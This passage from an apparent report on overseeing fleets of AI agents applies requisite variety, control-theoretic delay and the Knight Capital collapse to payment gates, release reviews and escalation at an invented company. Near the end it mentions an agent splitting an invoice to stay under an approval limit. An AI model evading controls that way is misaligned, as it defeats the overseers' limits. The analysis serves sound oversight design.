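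Refusing a release keeps the previous version running, so refusal is only as safe as that version. If the new version closes a security hole, refusing it leaves the hole open. If the supplier of the old model is about to withdraw it, refusal may soon leave the agents with no model. The company will sometimes want to release a version with fewer permissions, with one tool switched off, or to a few customers first.

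The quarterly review of the organization can refuse hardly anything, because the quarter it covers is already over. It could in principle switch off all 200 agents, but then customers would go unanswered and suppliers unpaid. Its likely findings (too few reviewers, a manager who hides errors, bonuses that reward speed) each need a different remedy.

So checks at higher levels tend to need more possible responses, while the number of decisions falls from 100,000 a day to one a quarter. An approve-or-refuse gate suits the level where the company already has it. At higher levels, it would offer too few responses, even though people there have time to consider more.

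### How much information a verdict can carry

Ashby's law in its simplest form counts responses. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, ask instead how much a controller gains by looking at the system. They measure uncertainty by entropy, *H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*), which is zero if the state is certain and one bit for a fair coin. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*C*) is the amount by which knowing the controller's state *C* reduces uncertainty about the system's state *X*. Their main result is

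Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*;*C*)

Here Δ*H*(closed) is the entropy that a controller removes when it observes the system before acting, and Δ*H*(open) is the most that a controller can remove without observing it. Each bit of information gained by observing lets the controller remove at most one additional bit of entropy.

In their example, the system is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. Flipping the bit without reading it leaves it equally likely to be either. A controller that reads the bit first gains one bit of information and can then always make the bit 0, which removes one bit of entropy.

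The company could face the same problem with releases. Suppose it has two versions of its payments agent and knows that exactly one has a fault, with each equally likely to be the faulty one. It can keep the running version or switch to the other. If it switches without a test, the chance of running the faulty version remains one half. A perfect test would reduce that chance to zero.

If the company can shut down both versions, it doesn't need the test. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, call this kind of action many-to-one because it takes several starting states to one final state. Such an action reduces uncertainty without any observation. Refusal is also many-to-one, so shutdown is the same exception as the repeated outcome in Ashby's table.

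Now take a gate that refuses 1% of requests. The entropy of its verdict is −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99, or about 0.08 bits. Someone who sees only the verdict can't learn more than that about the request, and will learn less if some verdicts are wrong. A gate that refuses 1% of requests at random has the same entropy and tells people nothing. Girolami and colleagues give Ashby's law in a form that allows for this:

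*H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*) + *H*(*R*|*D*)

*O* is the outcome, *D* the disturbance and *R* the response. The last term is the part of the response's variety that does not depend on the disturbance. For the random gate, this term equals *H*(*R*), so the two terms cancel and the gate contributes nothing.

0.08 bits can be enough for an action gate. If exactly 1% of requests are harmful, there are only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether a given request is harmful, so a perfect gate would need no more. The low figure becomes a problem when people use verdicts for other decisions. If a test gave the company only 0.08 bits of information about which of its two versions was faulty, at least 0.92 bits of uncertainty would remain. Even if the company made the best possible use of the result, its chance of running the faulty version would still be about one in three or worse.

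Together, the verdicts on the 1.5 million actions between two releases could carry as much as 121,000 bits, or about 15 kilobytes. But if the people reviewing the release get only the total number of refusals, they receive at most 20.5 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 1.5 million. Recording one of 16 reasons with each refusal would add up to 4 bits per refusal, or 0.04 bits per request. This would increase the information the gate can pass on by about half, and it seems easy to do.

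Some systems also become less predictable if nobody intervenes. Touchette and Lloyd apply their bound to a chaotic system in which every available action spreads the possible states further apart. If the spread doubles at each step, the controller has to gather at least one bit of information per step to keep it constant, and a controller that acts without observing the system only adds another disturbance. An agent that adapts through memory may behave a little like this, in which case it would need continued observation even after thorough testing.

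Entropy measures only how predictable an agent's actions are, so an agent that sends every payment to the same thief has an entropy of zero. Touchette and Lloyd treat limiting entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient. Girolami and colleagues suggest judging a regulator by a cost function suited to the task, which for the company would include the money lost.

### Attenuation and amplification

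If a check lacks enough capacity, then according to Beer, a company can reduce the variety that the regulator faces, increase the regulator's own variety, or do both.

Grouping cases is the simplest form of attenuation. If 16 kinds of invoice error need only four remedies, reviewers can work with four groups, and the variety falls from 4 bits to 2. Grouping loses nothing the reviewers need as long as all the cases in a group need the same response. A group such as "small payments to new suppliers" is worse because it probably contains both real suppliers and invented ones. The company can also attenuate by preventing some cases from arising. An agent that can pay only approved suppliers produces no payments to unapproved ones, and Telukunta and colleagues count restricted access to tools as attenuation for this reason.

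Adding distinctions doesn't help if the responses stay the same. Beer made this point to Ashby, a psychiatrist, by saying that psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so more precise naming didn't help them manage the illness. Likewise, a dashboard that sorts agents' behavior into 300 kinds of anomaly is of limited use to someone who can respond in only two ways.

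Amplification extends what a few people can do. Telukunta and colleagues list automated triage, summaries, tiers of escalation, sending people only the exceptions, and help from other AI systems as ways to do this. A rule that a reviewer writes in the morning can apply to all 100,000 actions that day, but the reviewer has still made only one decision. Beer thought that a high-capacity channel couldn't enrich a poor message unless the message had some power to generate detail. He wrote that a map reference has that power but an order to cut all costs by 10% doesn't. By the same reasoning, "compare each payment with its purchase order" is a better rule to amplify than "refuse payments over €10,000", because it draws on the details of each case.

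Some tools amplify and attenuate at the same time. A summary lets a reviewer get through more cases, but if it omits the detail that separates fraud from a typing error, the reviewer can't tell the two apart. Telukunta and colleagues want each escalated case to include what the agent intended, a score for how far it deviated, a proposed remedy and a link to the full record. The link matters most here because reviewers can use it to find what the summary left out, provided they have time to follow it.

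### The CASE inequalities

Telukunta and colleagues go further and turn Ashby's law into conditions on human oversight. One of them uses entropy:

*H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*O*)

*A* is the agents' behavior that needs regulating, and *O* is the oversight system. Unfortunately, every overseer meets this condition. The right side is the mutual information between *A* and *O*, which also equals *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O*|*A*). Since *H*(*O*|*A*) is never negative, the right side never exceeds *H*(*O*).

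The formula can't serve as a test because every reviewer passes it. A reviewer who approves everything has *H*(*O*) = 0. The verdicts give no information about the agents, so *H*(*A*|*O*) = *H*(*A*) and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. A reviewer who tosses a coin passes by a wider margin, with 1 ≥ 0.

A company could turn the same quantities into a real test by setting a limit on *H*(*A*|*O*), the uncertainty that remains after the overseers' review. Suppose the limit is 1 bit and there are 16 equally likely kinds of fault, which amount to 4 bits of uncertainty. The reviewer who approves everything and the one who tosses a coin would both fail, because each leaves all 4 bits.

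The other condition is that human variety, multiplied by the gain *G* from the amplifying tools, must at least equal the agents' variety:

*V*(human) × *G* ≥ *V*(agents)

Telukunta and colleagues want it to hold at peak load and want companies to block a deployment if it doesn't. This condition can fail, but whether it does depends on what one counts. Here are three ways to count for the invented company, assuming 16 kinds of fault that need different remedies and reviewers who can only approve or refuse:

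| What "variety" counts | Reviewers | Agents | Gain needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases a day | 4,320 | 100,000 | 23 |
| Remedies available and remedies needed | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| Verdicts, and combinations of working and faulty agents | 2 | 2²⁰⁰ | 8 × 10⁵⁹ |

Counting cases measures workload. A day of 100,000 identical payments would keep the reviewers just as busy, but its variety would be one.

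The number of possible responses can grow as fast as the number of possible faults. If each of 200 agents is either working or faulty, there are 2²⁰⁰ combinations, but a console with an off switch for each agent also has 2²⁰⁰ settings. To use it well, an operator needs to know which agents are faulty, which takes at most 200 bits. That is a lot to find out quickly, but it isn't astronomical. Telukunta and colleagues seem to be counting combinations when they argue that agents' variety grows combinatorially while human capacity is fixed, so that unaided oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially". Their argument is stronger for agents that are dangerous only in combination.

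Counting remedies comes closest to Ashby's meaning. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) makes this explicit by defining the environment to include only the conditions that require different behavior from the system. So if the company can deal with a thousand kinds of bad payment by refusing them, those thousand kinds count as one state.

Even then, *G* is hard to measure. A triage tool might triple the number of duplicate invoices that reviewers can handle but not help them with fraud, so it would have no single gain. The company would probably learn more from a drill in which it inserts examples of all 16 faults into the queue at the busiest hour and counts how many get the right remedy. The drill would measure the result without anyone having to estimate *V* or *G*. Telukunta and colleagues recommend staging failures to find out whether safeguards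 work.

The gain condition is more useful for tracking change. Telukunta and colleagues describe a "zero-touch deployment paradox", in which the better a company gets at releasing agents automatically, the faster it outgrows its oversight. If the invented company doubled its fleet to 400 agents, the gain it needs on workload would rise from 23 to 46, and the number of pairs of agents from 19,900 to 79,800. That is a good reason to budget for more oversight whenever one budgets for more agents. But the number of remedies needn't rise if the new agents are copies of the old ones doing the same work.

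### Matching at every scale

A check can have enough total capacity but have it in the wrong place. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam divide a system into components and pair each component *x* with the part of the environment *y* that it has to respond to. The system matches its environment if *H*(*y*|*x*) = 0 for every pair, which means that no component gives the same response to two situations that need different ones.

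The paper's simplest example is two thermostats in two rooms. They have to act independently if one room can need heat while the other doesn't, and switch on together if the rooms always need heat at the same time. Similarly, a national education policy fails towns with different needs, and letting each city set its own rules for a corporation that operates in many cities would be just as ineffective.

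*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014) defines the scale of a behavior as the number of components that take part in it. Scale is different from level. For example, a quarterly review that goes through 200 agents' logs one at a time is at the highest level but works at the smallest scale.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe a system by its complexity profile, which gives an amount of information *C*(*n*) for each scale *n*. They treat the system as a single part, then split it into two parts, then three, dividing one existing part each time, and add up the entropies of the parts at each stage. *C*(1) is the entropy of the whole system, and each later *C*(*n*) is the increase in the sum from *n* − 1 parts to *n*. The sum increases only if the two new parts share information, because that information is then counted twice.

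Take four checks that each approve or refuse with equal probability, so that each has an entropy of one bit. (Real gates refuse far less often, but this keeps the numbers simple.)

| | *C*(1) | *C*(2) | *C*(3) | *C*(4) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four independent checks | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Two pairs, each acting as one, with the first split separating the partners | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
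| Four checks that always act together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The sums are equal because the profile always adds up to the total entropy of the separate components, which Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call the sum rule. As long as each check has only one bit, the company can't add coordination without losing some independence. Their example is a hierarchy of seven people, each with a complexity of 3*c*. If everyone copies the leader, the profile is 3*c* at all seven scales, or 21*c* in total. Giving the subordinates some freedom raises complexity at small scales and lowers it at large ones, but the total is still 21*c*.

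Under the multi-scale law, a system can match its environment only if it has at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale. Suppose four deployments face unrelated problems, so that the environment's profile is 4, 0, 0, 0. Four checks that always act together have a complexity of only 1 at scale 1, where they need 4, so they fail. Now suppose instead that all four checks must refuse during an attack on all four deployments and approve otherwise, and that attack and no attack are equally likely. The environment's profile is then 1, 1, 1, 1. Four independent checks have no complexity at scales 2 to 4, so they also fail, even though they have four times the complexity they need at scale 1.

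The company can meet both needs by giving its checks more possible responses. Suppose each check keeps its own verdict and also has a second bit, a stop signal that all four share. Each check now has 2 bits, and the profile is 5, 1, 1, 1, which is enough for either environment. The total rises from 4 bits to 8. In practice, each deployment would keep its own payment rules, and all of them would obey a common order to stop.

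Someone still has to know when to give that order. The formalism describes which states occur together, but not why. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that two unconnected thermostats will both switch on if both rooms happen to get cold at once. If the aim is to heat both rooms or neither, the thermostats need a connection. Similarly, four payment gates might all react to a forged invoice if each receives it. If only one receives it, the other three will stop only if something warns them.

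The law also applies to every subset of the system, as long as we divide the environment in the same way. Spare capacity among the people who check customer emails therefore can't make up for a shortage among those who check payments, unless the email reviewers can switch to checking payments. A company that only compares its total number of reviewers with its total number of agents would miss this kind of shortage.

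Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam stress that their condition, like Ashby's, is necessary but not sufficient. A check can have enough complexity at every scale and still respond wrongly or to the wrong things. The company can therefore use both laws to rule out designs before it spends money on them, but it has to test the ones that remain.

### Harm that appears only in aggregate

Suppose the company has €500,000 in its account and that on a given morning each of its 200 agents has a 60% chance of receiving a genuine invoice for €4,000. The account covers 125 payments. On average 120 invoices arrive, but on about one morning in five there are more than 125, and the company runs out of money. Every payment on such a morning is correct, so a gate that examines each one alone approves them all.

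More careful examination wouldn't help. The chance of an overrun is about 23% if a particular agent has an invoice to pay and about 19% if it doesn't. Knowing whether it has one removes about 0.002 of the roughly 0.75 bits of uncertainty about whether the total will exceed the limit. By Touchette and Lloyd's bound, a gate that sees only this can control overruns just marginally better than a gate that sees nothing.

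The company could prevent the overrun without tracking the agents' combined spending by giving each agent a fixed share of the money, €2,500. The account would then be safe every morning, but no agent could ever pay a €4,000 invoice. A running total works much better because the gate could approve the first 125 payments and hold the rest. The gate would still rule on one payment at a time, but its decisions would depend on the spending of all 200 agents.

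Other harms have no total to cap. For example, agents might refuse 4% of refund requests from customers who write in English but 8% of equally good requests from customers who write in Polish. Each refusal may be defensible by itself because the rules leave room for judgment, so the difference can't be seen in any single decision. A sample of 1,000 decisions from each group would reveal it, because the gap of four percentage points would be almost four times its standard error.

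Telukunta and colleagues describe a similar blind spot in a scenario they built from real kinds of failure. One agent's mistake spreads through a shared record until other agents are locking accounts across the company, while the dashboards show every agent as "individually healthy".

In the refund case, the company has enough reviewing capacity, since its reviewers could get through 2,000 refund decisions in half a day. They would still miss the pattern if each of them judged every case on its merits and nobody compared the groups. Blocking decisions wouldn't fix the problem either, because no particular decision is the one to block. Someone has to change the agents' instructions, and a reviewer who can only approve or refuse single actions can't do that.

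## Matching each check to the time available

A check with enough reviewers, information and responses can still come too late. Some payments become final within seconds, while the damage from a badly designed bonus scheme may take a year to build up. The invented company therefore has to know how quickly each kind of harm develops before deciding who or what should guard against it.

### The time-to-harm condition

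A check can prevent a harm only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(intervene) < *t*(irreversible harm)

Suppose an agent starts paying a fraudster, and the payment becomes final after 20 seconds. Even if an alarm reaches a reviewer at once, a reviewer who needs a minute to decide will be at least 40 seconds too late. Software that blocks the payment within a fifth of a second has more than 19 seconds to spare.

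*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) proposes testing this directly by comparing the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the time that alerts and stops take under a realistic workload, including several runs at once. The workload matters because cases queue. If a fault sends 1,000 payments to the company's 12 reviewers at once, and each payment takes a minute to review, the last decision comes after 84 minutes.

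Faster reviewers would hardly help, but the company can hold the payment so that the 20 seconds don't start until someone has decided. Raftari concludes that consequential actions need such a pause, since monitoring afterward can't prevent anything. A pause delays the agent's work, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests suspending only the steps that need the held action's result, and checking those steps against current data before they run. An agent waiting for approval of one invoice could go on matching others. If the approval came three hours later, software would check that the account still held enough money.

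The company can also postpone the moment at which harm becomes irreversible. If it sends its payments to the bank in one batch at 5 p.m., reviewers have seven hours to stop a payment that an agent proposed at 10 a.m. (AI developers can buy time in a similar way by delaying the training of a model.)

So the deadline for a check depends on when the action becomes irreversible, which may be long after it finishes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a mix of approval points, live monitoring and batch review, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The company can't recall an email, but if it keeps backups of customer records for 30 days, a daily batch review of changed records looks quick enough.

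That deadline is right only if nobody acts on the false record before then. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that stopping the source of a problem may not undo effects that have already spread to other systems. If a second agent ships goods to the wrong address an hour after the record changed, the real deadline was one hour.

Automatic blocks are fast partly because they don't wait for anyone to understand the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* gives the usual sequence as detect, understand, decide and intervene, and notes that automatic limits can act before the second step. But somebody has to choose the trigger beforehand. Gardhouse and colleagues object that kill switches work only if people can anticipate the events that should set them off. A reviewer might notice an unexpected kind of fraud, but needs a minute to do it. Gardhouse and colleagues add that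 rolling a system back requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

The quarterly reviews are 90 days apart, and the agents take 9 million actions in that time. If a fault begins on a random day and makes one action in 1,000 wrong, the agents will make 4,500 errors on average before the next review starts. The review can prevent only harms that take longer than a quarter to become irreversible, such as staff forgetting how to do the agents' work by hand. *AI Agents Under EU Law* likewise suggests that organizations may need to review past actions, intervene in actions under way, and monitor the system continuously.

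### Correcting from old reports

Late oversight can also make things worse. Besides stopping single harms, managers keep adjusting what agents may do, based on reports about the past.

Suppose agents should be able to pay up to €5,000 without approval, but the limit is currently €6,000. Let *x* be the excess, which starts at €1,000. Managers adjust the limit at a rate of *k* times the excess shown in their latest report, and that report is *τ* days old:

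d*x*/d*t* = −*k*·*x*(*t* − *τ*)

With no delay, the excess shrinks smoothly to zero. With a delay, managers go on tightening after the limit is right, because their report still describes a time when it was too high. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out what happens when *k* is 1. Measuring time in units of 1/*k* extends the result to any rate of correction, so that everything depends on the product *kτ*:

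| *kτ* | What happens to the excess | Delay, if *k* is 0.5 per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1/*e* (about 0.37) | It shrinks without overshooting | Up to 18 hours |
| Between 1/*e* and π/2 (about 1.57) | It swings above and below zero, less each time | 18 hours to 3.1 days |
| Exactly π/2 | It can swing by the same amount forever | 3.1 days |
| Above π/2 | The swings grow | More than 3.1 days |

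With a one-day delay, *kτ* is 0.5. The limit overshoots harmlessly, dropping to about €4,960 on the fourth day before settling at €5,000.

With a seven-day delay, *kτ* is 3.5. Managers tighten the limit by €500 a day for a whole week, because every report they read that week describes the time before they acted. The limit is right on day 2, but it goes on falling, to €2,500 on day 7 and €2,000 on day 9. By then the reports show that it is too low, so the managers loosen it, and they overshoot again. On day 21 it stands at almost €12,900, and the excess is nearly eight times what it was at the start. (The next swing would take the limit below zero, which is impossible, so the equation stops being accurate there.)

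To the staff, these would look like unrelated problems. In the second week, agents stop at ordinary invoices, the reviewers' queue grows and suppliers complain. In the third week, large payments go through without approval. Each adjustment was sensible given the report that prompted it. The managers might well conclude that the agents had become erratic, although the agents did nothing differently.

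The managers could get newer reports or make gentler corrections. If their reports are a week old, *k* has to be below 0.22 for the swings to die out, and no more than about 0.05 to avoid overshooting, which means correcting only about 5% of the reported excess per day. This applies to routine adjustment. If agents are emptying the account, the company should stop them at once and work out the right limit later.

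Real reports vary in age. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) shows that a loop that is stable with a fixed delay is also stable with delays spread around the same average. The company can therefore use the average age of its reports to check that swings will die out, but not to rule out overshooting. Haskovec cites a result that, when delays follow an exponential distribution, overshooting begins once the average exceeds 0.25/*k*, compared with 0.37/*k* for a fixed delay. The average also doesn't help with the time-to-harm condition, because a single late alarm can let a payment through.

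A board that meets once a quarter can have the same problem, even though it doesn't adjust anything continuously. Suppose it always sees figures from one quarter earlier and corrects the whole excess they show. Starting from €1,000 too high, the excess in successive quarters is €1,000, 0, −€1,000, −€1,000, 0, €1,000 and €1,000. The cycle repeats every 18 months. The swings would die out if the board corrected less than the whole reported excess each time, and there would be none if it corrected no more than 25% of it.

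Regulators may face longer delays. Gardhouse and colleagues note that AI providers can generally use periodic reports to meet the EU AI Act's duties to update risk assessments. A report may be accurate when written but not cover what agents do afterward.

Beer's fourth principle of organization requires information to flow between managers, operations and the outside world "without hiatus or lags", and he thought that society lacked mechanisms to damp its oscillations. Every real channel has some lag, so nobody can follow the principle literally, but a designer can use *kτ* to work out how much lag is safe at a given rate of correction. This also means that "an exact replica" of the structure can't always include the same *k*. A rule that works well for a payments manager with day-old figures produces growing swings if the company copies it, with the same *k*, to a level where the figures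 are a week old.

### Fast loops inside slow ones

Engineers often control processes that run at different speeds by nesting control loops, so that a fast inner loop works within limits set by a slower outer one. At the company, software could check each payment against the current limit within a fifth of a second. The payments manager would use daily reports to adjust that limit, and the head of operations would set the target level less often.

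The outer loop has to run much more slowly than the inner one because whoever runs it judges the inner loop by its results. In the example with a one-day delay, the limit takes about six days to close 99% of the gap to its target. A head of operations who changes the target once a month can therefore see from the figures how the last target worked. If the target changes every day, each correction is only half finished when the next one begins.

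Two loops running at similar speeds may also correct the same fault twice. Suppose reports are two days old, and the payments manager and the head of operations both adjust the limit with *k* at 0.5. If only one of them adjusted it, *kτ* would be 1 and the limit would settle. With both adjusting it, the combined *k* is 1 and *kτ* is 2, so the swings grow.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, work out how several such effects combine when an AI agent is part of a control loop. The agent may adapt its own settings, switch between strategies, call tools that take time, or even change its goals while running. Leaving out the terms for redesign, their condition for stability is

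*γ* > *Lρ* + *βτ* + (ln *ν*)/*T*

On the left, *γ* is the rate at which errors die away if nothing else changes. Three effects use up the same margin. The first is adaptation, where *ρ* is its speed and *L* is how strongly it disturbs the system. The second is the total delay *τ*, weighted by *β*. The third is switching. Each switch can multiply the measure of error by up to *ν*, and *T* is the average time between switches, during which the error has to shrink again.

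In the simulation, *γ* is 0.609 per second, *L* is 0.8, *β* is 2.5 and *ν* is 2.2. With *ρ* at 0.15, a delay of 0.03 seconds and four seconds between switches, the terms for *ρ*, delay and switching add up to 0.392 and the system settles. With *ρ* at 3.5, a delay of 0.2 seconds and 0.4 seconds between switches, they add up to 5.271 and the system diverges.

With the same numbers, a longer delay means that switches must be further apart. If *ρ* stays at 0.15 and the delay is 0.03 seconds, the condition requires at least 1.9 seconds between switches. A delay of 0.1 seconds raises this minimum to 3.3 seconds. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, no interval is long enough, because adaptation and delay alone use up the whole margin.

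These figures can't be applied to a company, because Eslami and Yu model one agent in a feedback loop, with applications such as vehicles and robots in mind, and nobody knows the value of *γ* for a payments department. Their condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates it may still be stable. The diverging example exceeds the margin almost ninefold, so it is weak evidence about systems close to the margin. A separate test without delay or adaptation is more informative. The theory requires 1.30 seconds between switches, and the simulated boundary was near that, though the paper gives it as both 1.2 and 1.35 seconds.

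Two of Eslami and Yu's conclusions seem likely to carry over qualitatively. The first is that different people may each control one of the factors that reduce the margin. An engineer could update the agents more often, an analyst could let reports get older, and a manager could change permissions more often. Each change could be reasonable in size, but together they might use up the margin. Eslami and Yu therefore call for either a shared budget or a supervisor who regulates all the factors jointly.

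The other is to leave a gap between the thresholds for switching one way and switching back. For example, the company could tighten permissions when the agents' error rate rises above 2% and loosen them only when it falls below 1%. If the rate never moves by more than 0.1 percentage points a day, at least ten days must pass between changes. With a single threshold at 1.5%, small fluctuations could change the permissions every day.

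In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) describe an agent system they built with seven levels, from single tool calls that take seconds to a goal that takes a week. The levels are layers of one task, so all seven could sit inside a single deployment. Each level acts at its own pace and keeps a short file that summarizes the level below. Instructions pass down the levels, while summaries and requests for help pass up. A decision to kill an experiment is passed on unsummarized, because a summary might hide it.

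The system ran for ten days and reproduced a published result in machine learning, while a person checked on it once a day. The AI model in charge was activated 211 times. Each time, it read the files, applied rules it had fixed in advance, and went idle again. It sent the person 25 questions and saved the answers as standing decisions, which it read at every activation, so the person could guide a system that worked much faster than they could reply.

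A slow loop can improve a fast one. In one case, a worker agent stopped before the job it was watching had finished, which could leave a machine idle until the next wake-up. The first time, the system added a rule to every worker's instructions. When it happened again, the fix was a software guard that prevented workers from stopping while their jobs were running, and the failure didn't recur. The company could use its quarterly review in the same way. If the review found that agents were paying duplicate invoices, the company could make the payment gate block duplicates.

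Nijkamp and colleagues describe every level of their system by the same seven properties, including its timescale, its file, who acts there and how the level above detects its failures. The levels therefore have nearly the same form, but their mechanisms differ, because software and worker agents act at the lowest levels, a more capable model in the middle, and a person at the top. They call their campaign an existence proof rather than a benchmark. They didn't compare it with a system that ran every level at the same pace, so the campaign can't show that it worked because the levels ran at different speeds.

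If their seven levels were evenly spaced between one second and one week, each would be about nine times slower than the one below. The company's checks are spaced much less evenly. The interval between releases is about 65,000 times as long as the 20 seconds a payment takes, while the interval between quarterly reviews is only six times as long as the one between releases. A fault that does its damage over an afternoon or a week is too slow for the payment gate to detect, and the damage is done before the next release review. The company needs a check in between, such as a daily review of totals.

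### Orders, trading halts and whole firms

US stock markets have for years used checks that work at different speeds. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, adopted a rule for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that a broker must have controls to prevent erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset limits for each customer and for the whole firm. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Exchanges can also halt the entire market. Under rules they introduced in 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops all stock trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall stops it for the rest of the day.

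| Check | What it examines | When it acts | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order control | One order | Before the order reaches the exchange | Software compares the order with fixed limits |
| Firm-wide limit | A broker's total exposure | Before an order that would exceed the limit | Software adds up positions and blocks further orders |
| Market-wide halt | A stock index | During a large fall | Exchanges stop all trading for a set time |
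| Review and certification | A broker's system of controls | Every year | People examine the controls and the chief executive signs |

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, shows what can happen when the fast checks are missing. In late July 2012, it installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Because of a change made in 2005, this code could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough shares.

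When the market opened on August 1, the old code started processing customers' orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades, or almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the faulty code. Knight hadn't designed these as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. After the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one account. But the monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit, sent no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's technology staff tried to identify the problem while the firm stayed connected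 to the market and kept sending orders.

So Knight's staff were trying to understand the fault before stopping it, and they ran out of time. A much simpler control could have worked. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to anything that could block orders. At the average pace of the error, the position would have passed $2 million in about a second. Such a limit also partly addresses the objection that people must foresee what will trigger a kill switch. Knight only had to decide how much exposure was too much, without predicting that someone would forget a server.

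A market-wide halt would have been a poor substitute. Knight's trades accompanied price moves of more than 10% in 37 stocks, but the firm was buying some shares and selling others, so much of its effect on a broad index would probably have cancelled out.

The slower checks had failed earlier. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation, though a second technician could have caught the mistake at any time in the preceding days. The SEC (2013) added that in its reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, instead of considering how its order router might malfunction. The chief executive's certification for 2012 didn't state that the controls complied with the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty came more than 14 months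 after the 45-minute error, so it could only influence what Knight and other brokers did later.

The case supports using different mechanisms at different speeds, since a chief executive could not have stopped the orders within a second, and a limit on a single account is no way to assess Knight's release procedures. But the failures were alike in that the emails, the monitoring tool and the account limit all gave Knight information, and nothing was set up to stop the orders in response. A designer who checked that each level had a person or system to observe, decide and intervene might have found this gap.

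The comparison with AI agents has limits. Every order has a price and a quantity, so software can add up orders and check the total against a limit, but it can't do that with misleading emails to customers. Orders must also pass through an exchange, where someone can stop them all, whereas agents may act through email, databases and websites at once. Knight's old code was faulty, but it followed fixed instructions, so it couldn't look for a way around a limit. An agent that can't pay more than €5,000 without approval might split an €8,000 invoice into two payments.

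In markets, outsiders also have power over every broker. Exchanges can halt trading without a broker's permission, and the SEC can fine the broker afterward. The invented company controls all three checks itself, so a manager in a hurry might be able to switch off the fast check and delay the slow one.

### Which steps can't be compressed?

Oversight could still have the same structure at every level and differ only in speed where software can carry out all the steps. A payment would go through the same steps as a release, from a declared intention to a record, but in a fraction of a second instead of two weeks. This works for Fernandez's layers of governance, which share a formal definition but run on different timescales. The case for a shared structure is less convincing when steps depend on people or on events outside the company.

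Some evidence takes time only because a reviewer needs a lot of it, so in principle more agents can produce it sooner. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful, the company needs about 30,000 harmless actions in a row. A single agent would take 60 days to produce them. All 200 agents together would take just over seven hours, provided they do the same work and their errors are independent. That independence is doubtful if the agents share a model.

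Other evidence depends on events that more agents or faster software can't speed up. Suppliers notice missing payments when they close their monthly accounts, and customers who feel cheated may not leave until their contracts end. A payment gate can't wait for such evidence, so it has to use a rule based on what happened to earlier payments.

People who disagree about a release need time to read, question each other and change their minds, and they can't do this within 20 seconds. AI reviewers might be able to deliberate that quickly, with several models exchanging arguments about a payment before it becomes final. Human speed is therefore a weaker reason than it used to be for ruling out deliberation on single actions. But if the company also wants a person to understand the decision and answer for it, that person still needs time to read it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the feasibility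 of an intervention as depending on how often people have to intervene, how much effort it takes and how urgent it is, and finds that feasibility varies with the layer of oversight.

For single actions, then, people deliberate in advance, when they set the rule for payments over €5,000. Requiring deliberation on the form for each payment would either cause a delay or add a box that software ticks.

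Appeal is probably the hardest step to fit into a common sequence. Someone has to learn of a decision, find out the reason and make a case to a different reviewer, which takes at least hours. For a release, the company can finish the appeal before the decision takes effect. For a payment, the gate has to refuse first and let the supplier appeal afterward, which is acceptable if the payment can wait. If the gate wrongly approves an irreversible payment, an appeal can lead to compensation or a better rule, but it can't stop the payment.

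## Designing the gate for single actions

A payment that becomes final within 20 seconds leaves no time to investigate, so a gate for single actions has to rely on facts that other systems already hold. Salfeld-Nebgen bases this approach on professions such as medicine. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for interactions with other drugs and a valid licence. A different source confirms each of these, and nobody examines how the doctor reached the decision.

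### One payment, step by step

Salfeld-Nebgen's own examples are a software release and a prescription, but the design carries over to payments. Suppose an agent at the invented company wants to pay a supplier €8,000:

1. The agent declares the payment. A central hub returns a random identifier and a list of the evidence it needs, which here comes from the purchasing system, the warehouse and the supplier register.
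2. The agent asks each of the three for a statement. Purchasing confirms an order for €8,000, the warehouse confirms that the goods arrived, and the register confirms the supplier's bank account. Each service signs its facts together with its own name, the identifier and an expiry time, using a private key that the agent doesn't have.
3. The hub checks that the signatures are genuine, that every statement carries this payment's identifier, and that none has expired or is missing. If any check fails, it refuses.
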